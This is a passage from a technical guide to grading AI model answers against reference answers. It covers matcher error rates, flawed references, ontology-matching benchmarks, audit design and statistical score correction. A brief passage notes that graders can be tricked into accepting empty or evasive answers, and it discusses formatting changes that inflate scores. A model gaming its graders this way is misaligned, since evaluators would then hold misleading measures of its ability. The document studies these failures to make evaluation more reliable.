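With the retrieved material, Claude Opus 5.5 estimated overall accuracy at 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%, but only because its false acceptances and false rejections nearly cancelled out. These errors didn't cancel out for every system. When it had only the question and answer, it accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the system that queried the database, so it scored that system at 66.4% when the true accuracy was 52.6%. Qwen3-14B, also without a reference, ranked first a system that had no access to the literature and was right only 4.2% of the time.

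With a reference, Qwen3-14B reached a kappa of 0.673, far below the near-human agreement that smaller Qwen3 models reached on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. The match rules here were more complicated: medians could differ by 5%, a maximum needed the right citation, and a list of papers had to match exactly. Han and colleagues also ran a compressed version of the model, which may have performed worse. A small matcher may be good enough for single short answers, but evaluators shouldn't assume that it can handle answers with several parts.

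### When the reference is wrong

A matcher needs correct references to judge answers reliably. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with reference answers. They added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations. GPT-4 had written the references for these 40 questions, and they found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. After correcting these, they collected 1,200 responses from six models and had human experts grade them. The table shows how well GPT-4o's verdicts on single responses agreed with the experts' grades, measured by Cohen's kappa.

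| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| An expert's answer | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Without an expert's answer, GPT-4o graded little better than chance on the questions it couldn't answer itself. These are the questions where a reliable grader matters most. When given the experts' answers, Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, agreed with the experts more closely than GPT-4o did without them.

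Krumdick and colleagues also gave five graders bad references on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question, and 0.21 with a reference that looked right but contained an error. A plausible wrong reference is worse than none, mainly because it leads graders to reject correct responses. GPT-4o's answers, once experts had confirmed they were correct, worked nearly as well as references written by experts (0.61 against 0.69). Evaluators can save time by having a model draft the references, provided someone qualified checks them.

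Some graders overruled a reference because it was wrong. Their verdicts were right, but they had switched from matching answers to judging correctness, which is less reliable and hard to detect from the scores. A better prompt would have the grader apply the reference as written and separately flag it if it seems wrong, so that a person can correct it for all the models being graded.

### Simple prompts and yes-or-no verdicts

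More elaborate grading procedures don't necessarily help. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five designs on four expert-graded benchmarks with five models. The simplest design, which put the whole rubric, or scoring guide, in one prompt, reduced scoring error the most, by 9 to 25 percentage points. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria did consistently worse, and automatic prompt optimisation often added noise or fitted the prompt too closely to artificial examples. All of these designs graded without reference answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about matching. But matching is usually the simpler task, so it seems even less likely to need a complicated procedure.

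The choice between a yes-or-no verdict and a graded score can decide which model ranks higher. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) tested two models on 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD in which some questions have no answer in the passage. By exact match, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Claude Opus 4.6 by 86.66 to 85.21. When an answer failed exact match, a third model, gpt-6-luna, compared it with the references and scored it from 0 to 1. Adding these scores put Claude ahead, by 92.81 to 91.67.

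The reversal depends on partial credit. Claude had 493 answers scored between 0.80 and 0.94, a range meant for answers with a meaningful omission or addition, and Gemini had 275. Elsewhere, Sekharan and colleagues count only scores of at least 0.95 as matches. Under that threshold, Gemini is ahead again, by 89.1% to 88.4%, based on their published counts.

They also had gpt-6-luna judge the failed answers from the passage and question, without the references. It accepted 95.3% of Claude's answers to answerable questions, but only 35.5% of the same answers when it compared them with the references. Nobody checked the verdicts by hand, so the true share of correct answers is unknown. The lower figure is probably too low, because the comparison left out the question and required the answers to be equivalent in both directions, which penalises harmless extra detail. The higher figure may be too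 high, because the judge also accepted over 90% of the answers to questions labelled unanswerable in SQuAD. Some of those labels may be wrong, but it's unlikely that nearly all of them are.

Language-model graders can be tricked into accepting empty or evasive answers. However, *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) found that yes-or-no matching against a reference was fairly hard to game, and harder to game than graded scoring.

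### Evidence from ontology matching

Researchers in ontology matching have tested separately how well language models accept true matches and reject false ones. Qiang and colleagues gave ten models from 2024 pairs of names from large biomedical vocabularies and asked whether the two names were equivalent. The false pairs were different names that an aggressive stemmer had reduced to the same form. The better commercial models rejected over 80% of the false pairs.

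Some of the same models did poorly on matching names that differed only in formatting, such as "Hair_root" and "Hair_Root". Claude 3 Haiku was among the worst. Qiang and colleagues suggest that models may treat different formatting as a sign that the names come from different contexts. Including one example of such a match in the prompt helped considerably, but asking for a short explanation sometimes worsened the results.

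Splitting names into words and normalising case and punctuation found almost 100% of the true pairs, but the test apparently included only true pairs that text processing could find. Using a language model for these pairs adds cost and errors for no benefit. The open models accepted more true pairs than the commercial ones but also rejected fewer false ones, so part of the difference between them may be leniency rather than skill.

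In *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, LogMap decides the clear cases itself and passes the uncertain correspondences to a language model. For each correspondence, the language model receives both names, along with any synonyms and a broader category for each name, and answers true or false. Over nine OAEI tasks, about half of the uncertain correspondences were correct. The best combination, Gemini 2.5 Flash with synonyms in the prompt, accepted 82.2% of the correct ones and rejected 72.8% of the wrong ones. LogMap by itself accepted 85.2% of the correct ones but rejected only 24.2% of the wrong ones.

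The effect on the final alignments was much smaller. Average precision rose from 0.811 to 0.851, recall fell from 0.691 to 0.683, and F1 rose from 0.737 to 0.749. The language model couldn't recover matches that LogMap had never proposed or change cases that LogMap had already decided. On one task, it accepted only 48% of the correct correspondences, and F1 fell from 0.710 to 0.694. Overall, its effect was similar to that of a simulated expert who gives the wrong answer 20% of the time.

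A thousand questions to the Gemini models or GPT-4o Mini cost between one and four cents. The combined system came second of ten in the 2025 campaign's biomedical track for machine-learning systems.

### A cascade of rules, models and people

Together, these studies suggest grading in three stages:

1. Rules accept trivial matches and leave everything else undecided.
2. A language model compares each remaining response with the reference, using the question and the match rule.
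3. People decide the disputes. These include responses on which two models disagree and cases where a model reports that the reference looks wrong.

Feng and colleagues' data show roughly how many answers each of the first two stages would handle. Exact match would accept 67 of the 141 answers, all of them correct, and leave 48 correct and 26 wrong ones for the language model. If the model did only as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash did on LogMap's uncertain cases, it would accept about 39 of the correct answers and 7 of the wrong ones. The estimated accuracy would be about 80%, compared with 82% by human labels and 48% by exact match alone. About 16 of the model's 74 verdicts would be wrong, but the estimate would be off by only 2 points because the wrong acceptances and wrong rejections would mostly cancel. At the error rates of Claude Opus 5.5 in Han and colleagues' test, only about one verdict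 would be wrong.

The rules in the first stage have to be strict, because no later stage checks what they accept. A rule that accepts any response containing the reference answer is too loose. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) describes five responses in which a model said it had found nothing relevant, then gave general advice that happened to include the reference answer. The automated grader accepted all five, but human graders disputed those decisions. A containment rule would probably have accepted the responses too, and nobody would have reviewed them.

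Finding disputes in the second stage requires more than one model, because running one model twice will expose few of its mistakes. Han and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 300 answers twice, and it gave the same verdict on 99.7% of them when it was given the reference answer.

Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If $k$ graders have an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

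$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent graders. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between nine models, which makes them worth only 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would predict fewer than one. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth less than 2.6 independent ones, since $n_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed $1/\rho$. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten other models were worth 3.51, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors.

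Neither result comes from matching short answers to references, where the correlation could be lower. Still, a wrong or ambiguous reference would cause every matcher to make the same error, which would not show up as a disagreement. People should therefore also check a random sample of the responses on which the models agree.

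## Testing the grader on the cases that need judgement

A random sample of responses tests a grader mostly on easy cases. Suppose an evaluator compares a grader's verdicts with human labels on 1,000 pairs of response and reference, and 900 of the pairs are identical after simple normalisation. A grader that gets these 900 right but only 80 of the other 100 still agrees with the humans 98% of the time. A grader that gets the 900 and 95 of the other 100 right agrees 99.5% of the time. The first grader makes four times as many mistakes as the second, but their scores differ by only 1.5 percentage points.

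### Leaving out the trivial matches

OAEI has the same problem in its Anatomy track and also reports *recall+* there, the share of non-trivial correspondences in the reference alignment that a system finds. OAEI (2025) counts a correspondence as non-trivial if its two concepts have different normalised labels. The track's string-equality baseline, StringEquiv, links only concepts with the same normalised label, so its recall+ is always zero.

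The table shows some of the final 2025 results from Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues. OAEI announced preliminary results for 2026 on 25 September. The last column is an estimate based on the published figures.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall+ | Precision on non-trivial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcha | 0.951 | 0.931 | 0.941 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| LogMapLLM | 0.964 | 0.842 | 0.899 | 0.588 | 0.88 |
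| LogMap-Bio | 0.885 | 0.911 | 0.898 | 0.766 | 0.71 |
| LogMapLt | 0.962 | 0.728 | 0.828 | 0.288 | 0.79 |
| DRAL-OA | 0.83 | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| StringEquiv | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.766 | 0 | none returned |
| LSMatch | 0.952 | 0.634 | 0.761 | 0.037 | 0.31 |

StringEquiv returned 946 correspondences, about 943 of them correct. Since its recall was 0.622, the reference must contain about 1,516 correspondences, of which some 573 are non-trivial. Matcha found about 1,411 correct correspondences, of which 470 were non-trivial (82% of 573) and 941 were trivial. It returned 1,485 correspondences, and subtracting the 941 trivial ones leaves 544 non-trivial ones. Its precision on the non-trivial correspondences was therefore about 0.86 (470 out of 544).

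Any system that finds all the trivial matches has a recall of about

$$0.622 + 0.378 \times \text{recall+},$$

so ordinary recall can't show much difference between a good system and a poor one. Matcha drops only from 0.931 to 0.82 when the trivial matches are left out, but LogMapLt drops from 0.728 to 0.288. LSMatch barely improves on string equality. It returned 63 more correspondences than the baseline, but only about 18 more correct ones.

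LogMapLt and DRAL-OA have the same F1 but nearly opposite weaknesses. DRAL-OA finds almost twice as many of the non-trivial matches, but close to half of the non-trivial pairs it returns are wrong. If OAEI reported recall+ without precision, readers would not see these errors.

The same calculation works for graders. In Feng and colleagues' test, containment accepted 96 of the 115 correct answers, a recall of 0.83. Exact match had already accepted 67 of them, so containment accepted 29 of the 48 non-trivial ones, a recall+ of 0.60. Leaving out the trivial matches also lowers containment's agreement with the human labels from 85% to 72%.

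Recall+ depends on the normaliser that defines "trivial". A stronger normaliser leaves fewer and harder cases, so recall+ figures are comparable only if they were computed with the same normaliser.

The trivial matches still need a small test of their own, because two identical names can mean different things. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (Rovai, 2026) gives an example from two data models used by the UK government. An "Event" in the Information Exchange Standard (IES) lasts for a time and has participants, whereas an "event" in the Higher Quality Data Model (HQDM) is an instant with no duration. The correct HQDM match for the IES concept is "activity", but LogMap, LogMapLt and two language models all accepted "event". A model's answer can be ambiguous in a similar way, for example if its final answer is only "Cambridge" but refers to Cambridge, Massachusetts.

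### Wrong answers that are hard to reject

Recall+ covers only correct matches. Testing whether a grader rejects wrong answers requires *hard negatives*, wrong candidates that resemble the correct one. He, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-Friendly Biomedical Datasets for Equivalence and Subsumption Ontology Matching*, describe how they built such a test for OAEI's Bio-ML track. For each correspondence in the reference, a system has to rank the correct concept among 100 wrong ones, chosen in three ways:

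1. Fifty have names similar to the correct concept's. The names are split into word fragments, and a shared fragment counts for more if it is rare. In an ontology of 10,000 concepts, a shared fragment that occurs in 10 of them adds $\log_{10}(10{,}000/10) = 3$ to a candidate's score, while one that occurs in 1,000 adds only 1.
2. Fifty are close to the correct concept in the hierarchy. The search begins with its parents and children and moves outwards one step at a time.
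3. Random concepts fill any places that the first two methods leave empty.

The algorithm excludes any candidate that is also a known match. When the task is to find a broader concept, it excludes everything above the correct answer too, since those concepts are also broader.

One of the two measures, *Hits@K*, is the share of cases in which the correct concept ranks in the top $K$. The other, *mean reciprocal rank*, is the average of 1 divided by the correct concept's rank. If a system ranks the correct concept first, second and tenth in three cases, Hits@1 is 0.33 and the mean reciprocal rank is $(1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3$, or 0.53.

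Plain edit distance ranked the correct concept first in 73% to 88% of cases across the five tasks, so many of the cases weren't very hard. This is probably because the test didn't leave out trivial matches, where the correct concept has an identical name and no near miss can beat it. BERTMap, a system built on a small language model, ranked the correct concept first in 82% to 95% of cases.

A system can rank the best candidate first and still accept many wrong ones, because ranking candidates doesn't determine which are good enough to accept. On the task about tumours, BERTMap ranked the correct concept first more often than edit distance did (93.9% against 87.6%), but its final alignment had a lower F1 (0.711 against 0.759) and a precision of only 0.655. A grader usually sees one response at a time, so an audit should test its verdict on each near miss separately.

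Evaluators can make near misses for short answers in much the same way. For a reference of "Paris", these might include "Parish", which looks similar, and "Lyon", which is close in meaning. They might also include "France", if the match rule rejects broader answers. LASIGE, a computing laboratory at the University of Lisbon, designed a competition that tests for this last kind of mistake. Systems must choose both a concept and its relation to the source, and they get no credit for the right concept with the wrong relation.

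A person should check the near misses before anyone uses them. The Bio-ML algorithm can exclude only the matches listed in the reference, so if the reference is incomplete, some of the "wrong" candidates may be right.

### Cases where nothing should match

In the Bio-ML test, one of the candidates is always correct, so a system can do well by choosing the most similar one, even if it can't detect when a concept has no counterpart. OAEI's new track on defence and security ontologies lets systems abstain. Its ranking task covers two pairs of ontologies, and each query has 50 candidates, one of which is "NIL", meaning no match (OAEI, 2026).

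A grader that compares a response with a list of accepted answers may also choose the closest one when none of them matches. The audit should therefore include refusals, empty responses and answers that match nothing on the list. An easy way to get more such cases is to pair each response with the reference answer to another question. The grader should reject these pairs unless the answers happen to match, as when the answer to both questions is "No". A grader that accepts many of the mismatched pairs is unusable, but rejecting them is only weak evidence that a grader is good, because most of them will be obviously wrong.

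### An audit plan

The plan below puts these cases together. The sizes are a reasonable starting point and not an established standard.

| Group | Pairs | Source | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial matches | 100 | Real responses identical to the reference after normalisation | Human label, nearly always a match |
| Agreed cases | 200 | Other real responses on which two different graders agree | Human label |
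| Disputed cases | 200 | Other real responses on which the two graders disagree | Human label |
| Equivalent rewrites | 300 | References rewritten without changing their meaning | Match |
| Near misses | 300 | References changed just enough to make them wrong | No match |
| No-match cases | 100 | Refusals, empty responses and answers to other questions | No match |

The rewrites work as in Xin's audit of mathematics checkers. The evaluator should make them in the forms that models use, and divide the rewrites and near misses into categories such as units, dates, names and negation, because a grader may handle every date correctly and still fail on negation.

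The agreed cases need labels as well as the disputed ones, because systems can agree on a wrong answer. In *Improving Interoperability among Defence and National Security Ontologies*, Dilworth, Cotovio and colleagues (2026) ran several matching systems on eight pairs of ontologies for the defence and security track and checked the output by hand. Of the correspondences that at least two unrelated systems had proposed, between 67% and 94% were correct, depending on the pair.

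Agreement between systems also missed many correct matches. When the systems matched a NATO data model with an ontology for mobile devices, the hand-checked reference contained 274 matches. Only about 67 of these came from agreement, and LogMap alone had proposed about 193 of the others. Even the hand-checked reference can't contain a match that every system missed, so Dilworth and colleagues call it partial. They decline to report the systems' precision and recall against it because it would favour systems like those that helped build it. A set of test cases drawn only from answers that existing graders accept would have the same bias.

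Two people should label each of the 500 real responses separately, without seeing the grader's verdict, and then settle their disagreements with a third person. Chandak and colleagues' annotators needed about a minute per response for MMLU-Pro, and at that rate labelling every response twice takes about 17 hours of work. Harder questions could take several times as long. Dilworth and colleagues did most of their checking themselves and plan to measure agreement between experts later, so nobody knows how many of their labels another expert would dispute.

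Even a few wrong labels can make a good grader look bad. Suppose 800 of 1,000 responses are correct and 200 are wrong, and the labellers mislabel 5% of each group. They will label 190 of the wrong responses and 40 of the correct ones as wrong, 230 in total. A perfect grader accepts the 40, so it appears to accept 17% of wrong answers when it accepts none. OAEI's interactive track simulates similar errors for matching systems that ask a user for help. The simulated user answers 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the questions wrongly, and the track averages ten runs at each rate. An evaluator can likewise flip a few per cent of the audit's labels at random and see how much the results change.

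### How many cases are enough

An error rate from an audit needs an interval that shows how far chance could have moved it. The *Wilson interval* works well for small samples and low error rates. If the grader makes a share $\hat{p}$ of errors on $n$ independent cases, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

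| Cases | Interval with no errors | Interval with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0–7.1% | 4.3–21.4% |
| 100 | 0–3.7% | 5.5–17.4% |
| 200 | 0–1.9% | 6.6–14.9% |
| 400 | 0–1.0% | 7.4–13.3% |

For false acceptances, $n$ is the number of wrong answers in the sample, which may be small. Containment accepted 2 of the 26 wrong answers in Feng and colleagues' data, a rate of 8%, but the interval runs from 2% to 24%. If 80% of a model's answers are correct, a sample of 200 will include only about 40 wrong ones. The main reason to add near misses is that they supply as many wrong answers as the evaluator needs.

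The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Thirty rewrites of the same reference are not independent, because a grader that fails on one will often fail on the rest. Using one or two rewrites of each of many references is better.

The audit deliberately includes too many hard cases, so pooling its results would exaggerate the error rate. Suppose 60% of a model's real responses are trivial matches, 35% are agreed cases and 5% are disputed, and the grader's error rates on these groups are 0%, 2% and 40%. Weighting by how common each group is gives an overall error rate of

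$$0.60 \times 0 + 0.35 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 2.7\%.$$

Without the weights, the grader's error rate would be 84 out of 500 responses, or 16.8%. The evaluator needs the weighted rates of false rejection and false acceptance to correct a model's score. The invented cases have no natural frequency, so their results belong in a separate table organized by category.

### Contradictions between correspondences

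The audit so far requires someone to know the correct verdict for each pair. OAEI also checks whether a system's correspondences contradict each other, which needs no reference alignment. Suppose one ontology classifies tomatoes as fruit, and another, in which nothing is both a fruit and a vegetable, classifies them as vegetables. If a system matches "tomato" with "tomato" and "fruit" with "fruit", the merged ontology implies that every tomato is both, so there can't be any tomatoes.

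Formally, an alignment $\mathcal{M}$ between ontologies $\mathcal{O}_1$ and $\mathcal{O}_2$ is *incoherent* if, for some concept $A$,

$$\mathcal{O}_1 \cup \mathcal{O}_2 \cup \mathcal{M} \models A \sqsubseteq \bot,$$

which means that the two ontologies and the alignment together imply that $A$ has no members. Logicians distinguish this from *inconsistency*, where no possible world fits the merged ontology at all. (The Conference track's "consistency principle" is really about coherence.) The tomato example is incoherent but consistent, because a world without tomatoes satisfies it.

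Rovai shows how much a plain consistency check can miss. An expert had linked IES and HQDM with 13 close matches, which Rovai treated as exact equivalences. The merged ontology was consistent, but 100 IES concepts, including "Witness" and "Arrested", could no longer have any members. The alignment also created 218 new relations between concepts from the same ontology.

A single correspondence had caused all 100 failures. It linked "EventParticipant" to HQDM's "participant", which was one of 39 HQDM concepts that couldn't have members even before the merger. Linking "EventParticipant" to a broader HQDM concept instead solved the problem. The check had found a real fault, but it was in HQDM rather than in the expert's understanding of the terms.

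Coherence is a poor guide to whether the individual correspondences are right. In the defence track, Matcha returned 776 correspondences between the NATO data model and an ontology of buildings. Dilworth and colleagues estimate that only about 2% of the 662 that no other system proposed were correct, so roughly 650 were wrong. Yet the alignment produced no impossible concepts. On a pair of cybersecurity ontologies, the hand-checked reference made 2,506 concepts impossible, 70% of the total, and the systems' alignments made about as many impossible. Dilworth and colleagues take this as a sign that the two ontologies model the field in conflicting ways.

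In the 2025 Anatomy track, only four systems produced coherent alignments, all of them versions of LogMap. Matcha had the best F1, but its alignment was incoherent. He, Chen and colleagues point out that removing correspondences until the contradictions disappear can also remove correct ones. For the 2026 defence track, OAEI provides both repaired and unrepaired references for six pairs of ontologies and uses the repaired ones for its main results.

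### Contradictions between a grader's verdicts

Answers rarely have enough logical structure for a coherence check, but a grader's verdicts can still contradict each other. The closest equivalent is to grade the same response against two references that can't both be right, such as two options from a multiple-choice question. If the grader marks the response as matching both, at least one verdict is wrong, unless the response hedged between them.

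Another check is to swap the response and the reference, then grade the pair again. If the match rule treats both sides alike, the verdict should stay the same. When it changes, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so the share of pairs that change gives a minimum error rate. If the verdict changes for 12% of pairs, the grader is wrong on at least 6% of its verdicts across both orders.

The third check uses three answers to the same question. If the grader matches A with B and B with C, it should also match A with C. For example, a grader might accept "noon" for "12:00" and "12:00" for "12 pm" but reject "12 pm" for "noon". Many people misread "12 pm", so a language model might too. Responses from different models to the same question provide plenty of these triples without any labelling.

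Passing these checks is weak evidence that a grader is accurate. A grader that accepts everything passes the second and third checks. Exact match after normalisation also passes them, even though it rejected 48 correct answers in Feng and colleagues' test.

Another useful test is to change something that should affect the verdict. The OAEI (2025) report on the Pharmacogenomics track describes altering the drugs, genes and outcomes linked to each statement. When the statements had labels, these changes made no difference to LogMap's output, so it must have been using only the labels. To test whether a grader reads the question, an evaluator can keep the response "the capital of France" and the reference "Paris", but change the question from where somebody was born to what France's capital is called. The verdict should change from a match to no match.

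Some contradictory verdicts are correct under the match rule. Numerical tolerance isn't transitive, so correct verdicts can fail the three-answer check. They can also fail the swap check if the tolerance depends on the reference. With a tolerance of 1% of the reference, 99 passes when the reference is 100, but 100 fails when the reference is 99, because the tolerance is then only 0.99.

One-way rules, such as one that allows extra detail, are meant to fail the swap check. They should still pass the three-answer check in one direction, because if A includes everything in B, and B includes everything in C, then A includes everything in C. Bulian and colleagues' definition can fail even the three-answer check, because it also forbids excessive irrelevant information. B may add an acceptable amount to C, and A may add an acceptable amount to B, but the two additions together may be too much.

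An evaluator should use the match rule to work out which verdict to expect in each direction, and count only verdicts that differ from the expected one as errors. A short program can do this for numbers. For text, running the checks only on answers that should be fully interchangeable, such as two spellings of a name, is simpler.

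## How grader errors change scores, rankings and training

An audit gives an evaluator two error rates for a grader, one for false rejections and one for false acceptances. Together with a model's true accuracy, they determine what score to expect. Let $\theta$ be the true accuracy, $f_r$ the false rejection rate and $f_a$ the false acceptance rate. The observed score is, on average,

$$p = \theta(1 - f_r) + (1 - \theta)f_a.$$

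The first term is the correct answers the grader accepts, and the second is the wrong answers it accepts. Suppose model A is better than model B but formats its answers oddly, so the grader rejects more of A's correct answers than B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 57% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 2% |
| False acceptance rate | 2% | 2% |
| Correct and accepted | 54.00% | 55.86% |
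| Wrong and accepted | 0.80% | 0.86% |
| Observed score | 54.8% | 56.7% |

Model B appears to lead Model A by 1.9 points when it is really 3 points behind. With the other numbers unchanged, B scores higher than A whenever the grader rejects more than 6.8% of A's correct answers. A change of format can also raise a model's score without making it more accurate. If A's developers trained it to use the usual format and its false rejection rate fell to 2%, its score would rise from 54.8% to 59.6%.

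The order flips only because the grader's error rates differ between the two models. Rearranging the formula gives

$$p = f_a + J\theta, \qquad J = 1 - f_r - f_a,$$

so if the rates are the same for every model, the expected score rises in a straight line with true accuracy and the ranking stays correct. The gaps shrink, though. Statisticians call $J$ *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. In Han and colleagues' test on solar-cell questions, Claude Opus 5.5 had a $J$ of 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.58 without it. With those rates, a true gap of 10 points would show up as 9.8 or 5.8.

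The two kinds of error cancel out when the model's true accuracy $\theta$ equals $f_a/(f_a + f_r)$. The score is too high for models below that accuracy and too low for models above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so its errors cancel out at 75%. It would give a model with a true accuracy of 30% a score of 48%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% a score of 84%. Rule-based mathematics checkers accept hardly any wrong answers, so their errors cancel out only near zero accuracy and they score nearly every model too low.

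### Correcting a score

Solving the formula for the true accuracy gives a correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p - f_a}{1 - f_r - f_a}.$$

For model A this is $(0.548 - 0.02)/0.88 = 0.60$, and for model B it is $(0.5672 - 0.02)/0.96 = 0.57$, which restores the right order.

The method for correcting scores for grader errors comes from epidemiology. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and worked out how to adjust it. In grading, correct answers correspond to cases of the disease and accepted answers to positive tests.

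The formula assumes that the grader does better than chance, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. If $J$ is 0, the denominator is 0. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, a tutorial, explains that the share of positive tests then contains no information about the disease. Small samples can also produce impossible results, such as a negative accuracy when the share of answers the grader accepts is lower than its estimated false acceptance rate.

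In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the two rates from answers that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the grader scores $n$ answers, and the separate labelled sample contains $m_1$ correct answers and $m_0$ wrong ones. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\frac{f_r(1-f_r)}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{f_a(1-f_a)}{m_0}\right].$$

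The first term in the brackets comes from having a limited number of test answers, and the other two come from estimating the error rates. Dividing by $J^2$ magnifies all three. The table applies this formula to model A with 1,000 graded answers and 200 labelled ones, of which 120 are correct. The last row uses a different method, explained below.

| Method | Estimate and 95% interval |
|---|---|
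| Raw score | 54.8% ± 3.1 |
| Corrected, with exact error rates | 60.0% ± 3.5 |
| Corrected, with rates estimated from 200 labels | 60.0% ± 5.3 |
| The 200 human labels alone | 60.0% ± 6.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference with 200 labels | 60.0% ± 4.2 |

The raw score has the narrowest interval, but it misses the true value. In 10,000 evaluations simulated by Lee and colleagues, with error rates of 30% and 10%, the raw score's interval also almost never contained the true accuracy, except near the point where the errors cancel. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. The second row is too optimistic for most evaluations. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, several common ways of calculating the interval nevertheless treat the error rates as exact.

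Grading more answers would narrow the third row's interval, but never below ±3.9, because the error rates would still be estimated from the same 200 labels.

The correction also doesn't show which model is better. With the same design, model B's interval is ±3.8. If the two models' samples are independent, A's corrected lead is 3.0 ± 6.5 points. The evaluator would need nearly five times as many graded answers and labels to rule out a tie. Giving both models the same questions would reduce that number somewhat.

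If the grader is poor, averaging the same number of human labels may give a more precise estimate than the correction. Lee and colleagues calculated that the correction never does better when the grader's two error rates are equal and above about 15%, however many answers it scores. They tested seven language models as graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and none was accurate enough for the correction to help. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

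### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference* in 2023 as a general way to combine a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) cites eight papers since 2024 that apply it to AI evaluation.

The simplest version takes the grader's score on the full test and adds the average difference between the human labels and the grader's verdicts on the labelled sample. Suppose the grader accepts 56% of all the answers. On the labelled sample, people accept 60% and the grader accepts 55%. The estimate is 56 + (60 − 55) = 61%.

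A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and gives the grader a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{test}} - p_{\text{labelled}}).$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the share of the labelled answers that people accept, and the two $p$'s are the shares that the grader accepts on the full test and on the labelled sample. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the simple version, but the method chooses the $\lambda$ that makes the estimate most precise. For a useless grader, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels, whereas Rogan and Gladen's formula divides by a number close to 0 and becomes unstable. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more precise than Rogan and Gladen's formula for yes-or-no verdicts.

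The drawback is that the labelled answers must contain the same mix of right and wrong answers as the test. Suppose an evaluator labels model A's answers to easier questions, 80% of which it gets right. People will accept 7.6 percentage points more of these answers than the grader, but only 5.2 points more on the real test. The simple version would then put A's accuracy at 62.4% instead of the correct 60%. Rogan and Gladen's formula would still give 60%, provided the two error rates stayed the same, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it. If the labelled answers are a random sample of the model's answers on the test itself, this problem doesn't arise, and PPI++ is the better choice because its interval is narrower.

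### Why each model needs its own error rates

Evaluators can avoid the expense of labelling every model's answers by measuring the grader's error rates once and using them for all the models, but this can't fix a reversed ranking. With shared rates, the corrected difference between two models is the observed difference divided by $J$, so the correction enlarges the difference but keeps its sign.

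Fiedler tested this by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions. In biology, Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher. The table shows the estimates with Mistral Large as the grader.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
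| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The grader's $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing the raw difference of −12.7 by Qwen's $J$ gives almost exactly the −33.0 in the second row, so the correction made a wrong conclusion look much stronger. Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence, but Gemma's $J$ was so close to 0 that the interval became too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead, and its interval excluded the true value. Results were similar with Gemma 4 31B as the grader.

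The mathematics questions show the risk of relying on a statistical test to justify shared rates. Gemma was ahead of Qwen by only 0.3 points. Mistral Large's $J$ was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. Yet using shared rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

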